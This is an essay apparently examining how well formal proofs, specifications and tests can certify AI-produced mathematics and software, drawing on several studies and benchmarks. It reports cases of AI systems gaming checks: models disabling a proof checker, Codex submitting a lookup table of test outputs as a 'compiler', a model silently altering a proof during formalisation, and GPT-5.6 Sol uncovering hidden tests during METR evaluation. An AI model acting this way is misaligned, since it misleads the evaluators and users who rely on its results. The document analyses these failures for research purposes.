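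Outside mathematicians have confirmed little of the collection so far. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He found seven notable, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs that Lean has not checked. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

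Mathematicians have more AI manuscripts without a Lean proof than they can review and no quick way to find the mistakes in them, which is the situation Bowkis and colleagues fear. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version.

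Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the written proof and the Lean version don't match. In one step, the written proof limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function (measures of how fast it changes, how fast that rate changes, and so on). The Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result by a different route. In another step, the Lean version uses a different formula and argument.

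They give a simpler example of how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI model a faulty proof of this, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When they asked the model to write the same argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but it would be a mistake to take this as confirmation of the original argument.

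The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate OpenAI's result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but they have to separately check any step they want to reuse from the written paper.

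A more serious problem arises when the theorem is not the intended one. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for number 124 on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but it solved a much easier problem than Erdős had intended because, as Terence Tao explained, Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his papers.

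### The Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, wrote with its model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is a claim about the points where a certain function equals zero, and it determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had confirmed it for trillions of these points. Mathematicians did not accept this as proof, because there are infinitely many points and a pattern can hold for a very long time before it fails. For example, one standard formula for the number of primes below a given value gives too high an answer for every value anyone has tried. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes be too low, but the smallest numbers for which mathematicians know this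 happens have 317 digits.

Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. He admitted that he was not yet an expert on the parts that Claude had worked out. Yet within a day, the volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they list four things that they had confirmed:

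1. The library's statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had examined it carefully.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools had compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it.

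Two of those checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland also ran his own check and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

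James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*. He also said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true, which they still don't know. Even so, this is a very clear example of people validating an AI's work without understanding it. They could do so because the hypothesis had an exact statement, short enough for experts to examine, before the proof existed. Most people who need a grid controller or a drug have no comparable statement of what they need.

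### Specifications that leave something out

A program that ignores hi and always returns lo would also meet the midpoint program's specification, since lo lies between lo and hi. A search that used this program would work through the list one entry at a time, and could take a billion steps to search a billion entries when about 30 are enough. The engineer could fix the specification by also requiring the result to be equally far from both ends, give or take one position. But she has to notice the problem first, and the checker won't reveal it because the bad program's proof is valid.

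Bursuc and colleagues looked for this kind of gap in a random sample of the programs that had passed. In roughly 9% of cases, the specification was too weak. In another 15%, it was a poor translation of the original, usually because a language model had translated it from one programming language to another. So in about a quarter of the sampled programs, the proof established something other than what the task's designers had intended. These were small textbook tasks, and specifications for larger systems have more places for such mistakes.

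Some models also tried to cheat by switching off the checker with a command that makes it accept anything. The researchers wrote scripts to detect such tricks and prevented the models from changing the specifications, because a model could otherwise replace them with a condition that is always true.

This protection disappears if AI also writes the specification, which Kim says is already happening. Using AI for this saves a lot of work, since few people can write formal specifications. But if developers train an AI to produce programs that pass the checker, the training will favour specifications that are easy to satisfy. Someone then has to judge whether the specification captures what people need, which is a much less precise task than checking the proof.

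Advocates can fairly reply that this still leaves people with much less to read. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes about a line of Lean, plus the library definitions it uses, compared with 17 million lines of proof. Developers can also have several people write the specification separately and look for differences. But Kim sensibly recommends also testing each proposed property on the real system, as well as proving it, because a property may hold in the mathematical model and fail in use.

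### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof about a physical system applies to a mathematical description of it, which may be unrealistic. While working on Amazon's drone programme, Cook examined formally verified software for avoiding collisions in the air. He found that the guarantee held only under conditions such as the two aircraft flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. He points out that aircraft that flew so perfectly would not need the software.

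Even for software, most bugs in formally verified systems seem to come from the assumptions behind the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems (programs that run across several computers) and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about the surrounding parts, such as the network and the file system, and none was in the logic that the designers had verified. This is strong evidence both that proof works on what it covers and that somebody should test the rest. Kim describes an authorisation system (software that decides who may do what) whose core logic engineers had formally verified. Her team still tested whether the assumptions held where the system connected to other software, and found issues that the developers had to fix before release.

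In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a LessWrong post, Andrew Dickson makes the broader criticism that the most serious threats from AI involve biology, machines and people, for which nobody has models exact enough to support a proof. For example, engineers might prove that a machine that makes DNA to order refuses every sequence on a list. But to prove that it can never make anything harmful, they would need to know what every possible sequence does in the human body. Dickson adds that even with a good model, they would need very detailed measurements of the real situation to apply it.

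Social effects are at least as hard to model. A valid proof that relied on Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Their world model can allow for a range of possibilities, so it doesn't have to be exact. For example, engineers could prove that the controller is safe for any demand up to 20% above the highest on record, without predicting next winter's demand. They could also monitor the grid and switch to a simpler controller if demand goes above that. This is a good reply for systems that people understand fairly well, though allowing for more possibilities makes the proof harder and may rule out better designs.

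It still leaves the question of how often the real world will stay within the model. Suppose engineers have proved that the controller never causes a blackout under the model's assumptions, and those assumptions hold in 99.9% of weeks, independently from week to week. Over ten years, or 520 weeks, the chance of at least one week outside them is

1 − 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 41%.

There may be no blackout in such a week, but the proof doesn't rule one out. The engineers also can't prove the 99.9% figure. They have to estimate it from records and experiments, so the guarantee for the real grid can be no better than that estimate.

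### What proof can cover today

Proof works best for theorems whose statements are exact and well examined, and AI can now prove some of these with arguments that no person can follow. It also works for small programs whose correct output can be defined exactly, such as a routine that sorts a list or encrypts a message. Larger programs can be proved correct too, but this takes much longer. Tegmark said in 2025 that his collaborators were working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

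Proof can cover some small neural networks too. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. Today's leading AI models are far too large for that method, and it would be hard to decide what their specification should be. In a drug trial, proof can cover the software used but not the drug's effect on patients.

For the grid controller, engineers could verify a small program that sits between it and the switches. For each action the controller proposes, the program would calculate the resulting current in every line and block the action if any line would exceed its limit. Engineers could prove that the program does this for every possible proposal without knowing how the controller chooses. They would still have to measure how well the calculated currents match the real ones. And if a storm brings down three lines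 at once, every action, including doing nothing, may overload something, in which case blocking the controller won't prevent the damage.

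## How much a limited number of tests can establish

Even with a proof, engineers have to estimate some things from experience, such as how often the real grid stays within the model's assumptions. Without a proof, they have to judge the whole controller from experience. Several years without a failure would be encouraging, but would put only a loose limit on how often the controller might fail in future.

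### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a design fails in a single trial. Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances in the others. The chance of no failure is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)ⁿ in n independent trials. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

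(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This result is called the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, for example, p could still be as high as 3%. It may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that.

Suppose the region wants fewer than one grid failure per 100 years. If each year counts as a trial, p must be below 0.01, so the engineers need about 300 years without a failure. If the controller fails once in that time, they need about 470 years in total. Ten similar grids could provide 300 years of experience in 30 years, but the same storms hit neighbouring grids, so their failures would not be independent.

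To show that a system fails less than once per billion hours, engineers would need to test it for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

### Testing aircraft software

Aviation has a target of this kind. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites American guidance that civil airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although the figure excludes software faults. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

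Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a target ten times stricter at NASA, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

| Copies running at once | Expected time until the first failure |
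|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. A single failure is also too little data for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Engineers can fix bugs as they find them and project the improvement forward, but this may not save enough time. Butler and Finelli tried it with published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after its programmers removed 23 bugs, but they could expect to wait 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to appear.

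Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

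Littlewood and Strigini concluded in earlier work that engineers could build extremely reliable software and not know it until people had used it for a very long time. Some readers took this to mean that no test could ever support a claim beyond some fixed level of reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading, pointing out that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Some safety systems, for example, need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control needs a huge network of programs.

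### Driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles of driving. At the usual 95% confidence, the cars would need to cover these distances:

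| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the better the cars get, the harder their safety is to measure, because there are fewer failures to count. An AI that designed increasingly safe grid controllers would create the same difficulty.

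RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that people might be unable to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the roads. The evidence has arrived in roughly that way, from cars already in use. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver.

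Waymo's more detailed figures cover the first 220.6 million of those miles. The company reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 50. These are Waymo's own figures, though peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The gap is much too large to be chance, and it took far fewer miles to establish than a 20% improvement would have.

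However, the comparison doesn't include a separate figure for deaths, so it leaves the hardest of Kalra and Paddock's questions unanswered. It was also made after the decision to carry passengers. A regulator who required this much evidence before that decision would still have had to let the cars drive the same distance to collect it.

### Ways round the problem

Engineers can run tests faster than real time, and the less often a system has to act, the less time the tests take. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one that handles an input every hour would need 32 years. The grid controller acts every five minutes. If a computer could simulate each step in a tenth of a second, the 300 years of testing that the region needs would take about five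 weeks.

This makes simulation very attractive for the grid, but the result would apply to the simulated grid and not necessarily to the real one. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that, as computers had become faster, the main limit had shifted from the number of tests to whether engineers can trust the simulation and the test oracle. This trust is easy to misplace, as with the heating controller that did well in its simulator and poorly in the factory.

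Engineers also shorten tests by making conditions harsher than normal. A bridge that holds twice its rated load will probably hold the rated load for years. Software often has no equivalent of load, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs that nobody would recognise as stressful. A controller might handle a severe storm and then fail on a mild night when two sensors give the same reading.

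Another approach, called redundancy, is to have several teams write the same program and use the answer that most versions give. Suppose three versions each make a mistake in one calculation in a million. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong together in only about three calculations in a trillion. At one calculation per second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the mistakes are not independent, the chance of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour.

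John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. One reason is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and another is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

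Testing can't easily rule out that versions of a system will fail together. Butler and Finelli describe a system whose versions do so about once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure, so engineers might assume the versions fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Combining controllers designed by copies of one AI would be especially risky, since Bowkis and colleagues expect such copies to make the same mistakes.

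**Past success.** Engineers also rely on what they knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini analyse this with Bayesian statistics, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. For an observer with no earlier evidence, the chance that a system that has run for time T without failing will last a further time t is

T / (T + t).

With only the test to go on, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 300 years without a failure, the grid controller would have a 75% chance of getting through the next century. To be much more confident, the engineers need good reasons that don't come from the test. If they want an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand, they must already be almost that confident of reaching a million before they begin.

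A developer's record could supply such a reason, but usually a weak one. If all n designs produced by a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Even this figure assumes that the next design is similar to the first ten, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Changing a trusted design in small steps helps because each version can build up its own record, but that advantage is lost when an AI produces a completely new controller.

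Regulators have responded partly by requiring tests to show less. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to show very high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidance for nuclear power went further, telling designers never to assume that critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so a plant had to have other safety systems. By the rule of three, engineers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 with 30,000 successful tests, which is often feasible. The grid engineers could do something similar by giving the controller's safety relay a simple design of its own and testing it separately.

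### How far to trust a design that has passed

A controller that fails once a century on average has a 5% chance of getting through 300 years of tests without a failure. If a controller does get through, the chance that it fails that often isn't necessarily 5%, because that also depends on how many of the controllers the engineers tested fail that often.

Suppose a share g of the candidates are good, a good one passes with probability s, and a bad one passes with probability f. Out of N candidates, N × g × s are good and pass, and N × (1 − g) × f are bad and pass. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a design that has passed is good:

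g/(1 − g) × s/f.

The first fraction is the odds before the test, and the second is the factor by which a pass multiplies them. If a test passes almost every design, good or bad, s/f is close to 1 and the engineers learn almost nothing from a pass.

In each of the following cases, the AI produces 10,000 candidates and 99% of the good ones pass:

| Share of good candidates (g) | Chance of a false pass (f) | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a passed design is good |
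|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4,950 | 500 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4,950 | 2,500 | 66% |

The test is equally accurate in the first two cases, rejecting 99% of bad designs and accepting 99% of good ones. In the first case, a design that passes has only a 50% chance of being good, because bad candidates outnumber good ones by 99 to 1. If the AI gets half its designs right, a design that passes the same test has a 99% chance of being good.

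### How optimisation pressure changes a test

The chance of a false pass depends on the designs as well as on the test, and it can rise sharply if the AI has learned what the test rewards. This is the effect of optimisation pressure, and it doesn't require an AI that wants to deceive anyone. Suppose a task is beyond the AI's ability, so that all its designs are bad, and each has a separate 1% chance of passing a simulated test. If it submits one design, the chance of a false pass is 1%. If it can try 100 designs in the simulator and submit one that passes, the chance is

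1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The engineers see only the submitted design and its perfect score. Training the AI on test results can have a stronger effect than having it try designs at random, because it learns which kinds of design pass. In theory, someone could also hide a flaw so well that no feasible test would find it.

The engineers can protect themselves by checking the design on a second simulator that the AI has never used. If the second simulator also passes 1% of bad designs, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that a bad design passes both falls to about 0.6%. The second simulator adds little if both leave out the same thing, such as the ageing of transformers. The engineers also lose most of the protection once they let the AI see the second simulator's results and try again.

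So a better AI tends to raise g, while optimisation pressure raises f. A design that passes becomes more likely to be good if the odds g/(1 − g) grow by a larger factor than f, and less likely if f grows by more. Between the first and last rows of the table, the odds rise 99-fold and f rises 50-fold, so a design that passes is more likely to be good in the last row, even though the test there accepts half of all bad designs.

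This favours the optimists when AI starts from a low level. When most of its designs are already good, a smaller rise in f can cancel the improvement. Suppose g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and f from 0.01 to 0.1. The odds that a design is good before testing grow fourfold, but f grows tenfold, so the share of bad designs among those that pass rises from 1% to about 2.5%. People may also respond to a better AI by asking for more ambitious designs, which would lower g again.

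For most kinds of design, nobody has measured which of these effects is larger. Researchers have measured false passes in AI-written software, where they can run more thorough tests afterwards. For the grid controller, the engineers could plant known faults in some designs and count how many the test catches. This would give them a rough estimate of f, but it would probably be too low, because they could only plant kinds of faults that somebody had thought of.

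### When false passes become rarer but worse

Expected harm can rise even as a pass becomes more trustworthy, because engineers may install the controllers more widely. In the first row of the table, half of the controllers that pass are bad. If engineers install each one in a single town, where a bad one causes $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $500,000 per controller. In the second row, only 1% of the controllers that pass are bad. If that makes engineers confident enough to install each one across a whole region, where a bad one causes $100 million of damage, the expected damage is $1 million per controller.

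The faults that testing misses may also be worse than average. Engineers find and fix the faults that show up in ordinary weeks. Those that remain are more likely to appear only under a rare combination of events, such as a heatwave during repairs, when the grid has the least spare capacity. Many rare faults are harmless, however.

### Tests that miss the point

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive, and that nobody can reliably calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Waymo says that the cities it serves have no significant snow and that its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that its cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The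 company's miles are good evidence of how its cars drive in Phoenix, but they would be weak evidence of how the cars would drive in a Minneapolis blizzard.

Even a representative test may include few of the conditions that matter most. If a certain kind of storm hits the region once in 50 years, 300 years of tests will include about six. A controller that survives all six could still fail in up to 39% of such storms. The engineers would learn more by simulating 300 of these storms. If the controller survived them all, it would fail in at most about 1% of such storms, or once in 5,000 years. But the engineers would need to know what the storms are like and how to simulate them, and they could simulate only the dangers they had thought of.

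**Delayed effects.** Under the rule of three, 300 controllers running for one year provide as much evidence as one controller running for 300 years. This is fair if a failure is equally likely at any time. But if the controllers slowly wear out circuit breakers and the first breakers fail in the fifth year, a one-year trial won't reveal the problem, even in 3,000 districts. Butler and Finelli also assume a constant chance of failure, and note that the testing problem is harder without that assumption.

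More tests also don't help if the test oracle can't recognise the fault. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of this in a mathematical model of AI evaluation. An evaluator who can't tell two things apart has to treat them alike, and a pass from an evaluator who misses important differences looks the same as a pass from a competent one. A design with such a fault is as likely to pass as a good one, so s/f in the formula is 1 however many tests the engineers run.

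An oracle that checks only whether the grid collapses will miss overheated lines. Mahran argues that harder test questions don't solve this problem, and that adding another evaluator helps only if it can distinguish cases that the others can't. A second blackout alarm would not help here, but a thermometer on each line would reveal the overheating.

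## Whether AI-written software that passes its tests is correct

Researchers can measure false passes in software by having an AI write a program and revise it until it passes a set of tests, then running tests the AI has never seen.

### Visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 programming tasks. The reference programs that come with the tasks range from about 1,500 lines of code to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system. For each task, the AI receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, and it can run the tests and revise its program many times.

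Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests mostly combine several, as real users do. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test combines all three in one query. The AI's specification includes a warning that users will combine features, and the reference versions pass every test, so the hidden tests don't require anything new or impossible.

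Nearly all the AI systems scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but they often scored much lower on the hidden tests. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

The most extreme case came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's tool Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, where its own "compiler" looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the version with the highest visible score, which was the lookup table.

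Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores "reward hacking", the usual term for scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. The term makes the difference sound more deliberate than it usually was. Exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, the AI wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed to share the information they needed when a user combined features. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its visible score would mislead a prospective user equally whether or not the AI had meant to cheat.

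### Longer programs and stronger models

The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the length of the program. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues also found that the gap exceeded by only one run in ten rose by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short programs had larger gaps than some long ones.

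They suggest that longer programs have more parts that can interact. A hundred features can form 4,950 pairs, and a set of tests that covers each feature once will miss nearly all of them. The study's design may also have contributed, because the longest tasks had about nine times as much code as the shortest but about as many visible tests (54 on average, compared with 53). A developer who wrote tests in proportion to the code might see a smaller effect.

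Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. The pattern was clear, although Zhao and colleagues used a crude measure of strength, scores on a general knowledge exam. Strong and weak models scored almost the same on the visible tests, while the strong models did much better on the hidden ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that solutions get harder to evaluate as AI improves, because a better AI produced fewer false passes on the same task with the same tests. But people give better AI longer tasks, where the gaps are larger, and the study doesn't show which effect is stronger in practice.

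Giving the AI more attempts did not reliably narrow the gap, and sometimes widened it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, AI systems tried to speed up pieces of code used for training other AI models. The visible score measured how fast each piece ran by itself, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained with it. The share of tasks in which the AI improved the visible score but not the hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some increase was likely anyway, because a task could count only if its visible score had improved, which is more likely after more steps. Still, one would expect optimisation pressure to have this effect.

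Better visible tests helped on only some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. They concluded that extra tests help an AI that could have written the right program but had no reason to, and may not help if the task is too hard for it.

### A compiler that people supervised

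Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It has 186,000 lines of code and passes a set of more than 900 test programs that developers use to check real compilers. It scored 97.8% on the visible new tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones.

The compiler did well on valid programs, so nearly all the failures came from 61 hidden tests in which it should have rejected an invalid program. For instance, it accepted a program that gave three numbers to a function that takes two. The score implies about 50 failures among the 299 hidden tests, so the compiler must have accepted most of the 61 invalid programs. The established tests contain only valid programs, so the AI and its supervisors could not have learned of the problem from them.

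This was a much better result than the lookup table, and many people could use such a compiler without trouble. But a programmer who made one of these mistakes would get no warning. The hidden tests revealed the fault because Zhao and colleagues had included invalid programs, not merely because the tests were hidden. If they had left these out, as the established tests did, the compiler would have seemed almost perfect.

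### What maintainers would accept

Researchers can also ask the people who maintain software whether they would accept an AI's work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind in March. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. The AI reads a description of a problem and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), which must pass tests that the AI can't see.

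Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They weren't told who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would still have been rejected.

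But fewer than half of those patches were necessarily wrong. Some failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but poor code quality was the only fault in many more patches. A badly written controller could still keep the power on, though engineers would find it harder to repair.

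The study also put the AI at a disadvantage by giving it a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better. METR found some sign that acceptance by maintainers was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. This is weak evidence that passing a test is becoming less informative.

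### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be wrong in the other direction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark that one of its older models had often failed to solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them:

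| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that a correct patch need not have | 35.5% |
| The tests check for something the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked for fixes to three faults.

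The audit deliberately targeted problems that were hard for a model, so its 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. That figure amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems. Wrong rejections may therefore be fairly uncommon outside the hardest problems, although 27 is a small sample.

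Some models passed flawed tests because they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required a setting that its description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Blocking an AI's access to a test therefore doesn't hide the answers if they were in its training data.

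OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. A model can easily pass a broken task when the tests check too little, which the engineers thought was the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks. The reviews don't show how many other passes came from memory or good guesses.

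Wrongly rejecting a good program usually does less harm than accepting a bad one. But tests that reject good programs make a pass weaker evidence of correctness, because they lower the share of good programs among those that pass. If developers train AI on such tests, they also reward it for guessing what the tests require instead of writing what the user asked for.

### An AI that found the tests

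In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR normally gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it submitted trial versions containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

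| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the attempts as failures may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

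Even the lowest figure assumes that METR caught most of the cheating, since any attempt it missed would count as a success. The hidden tests that exposed the lookup-table compiler are also vulnerable to cheating. They are useful only if the AI can't find them, and a more capable AI may be better at finding them. Developers can make the final tests harder to find by running them on a separate computer that the AI can't reach.

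### The rewriting of Bun

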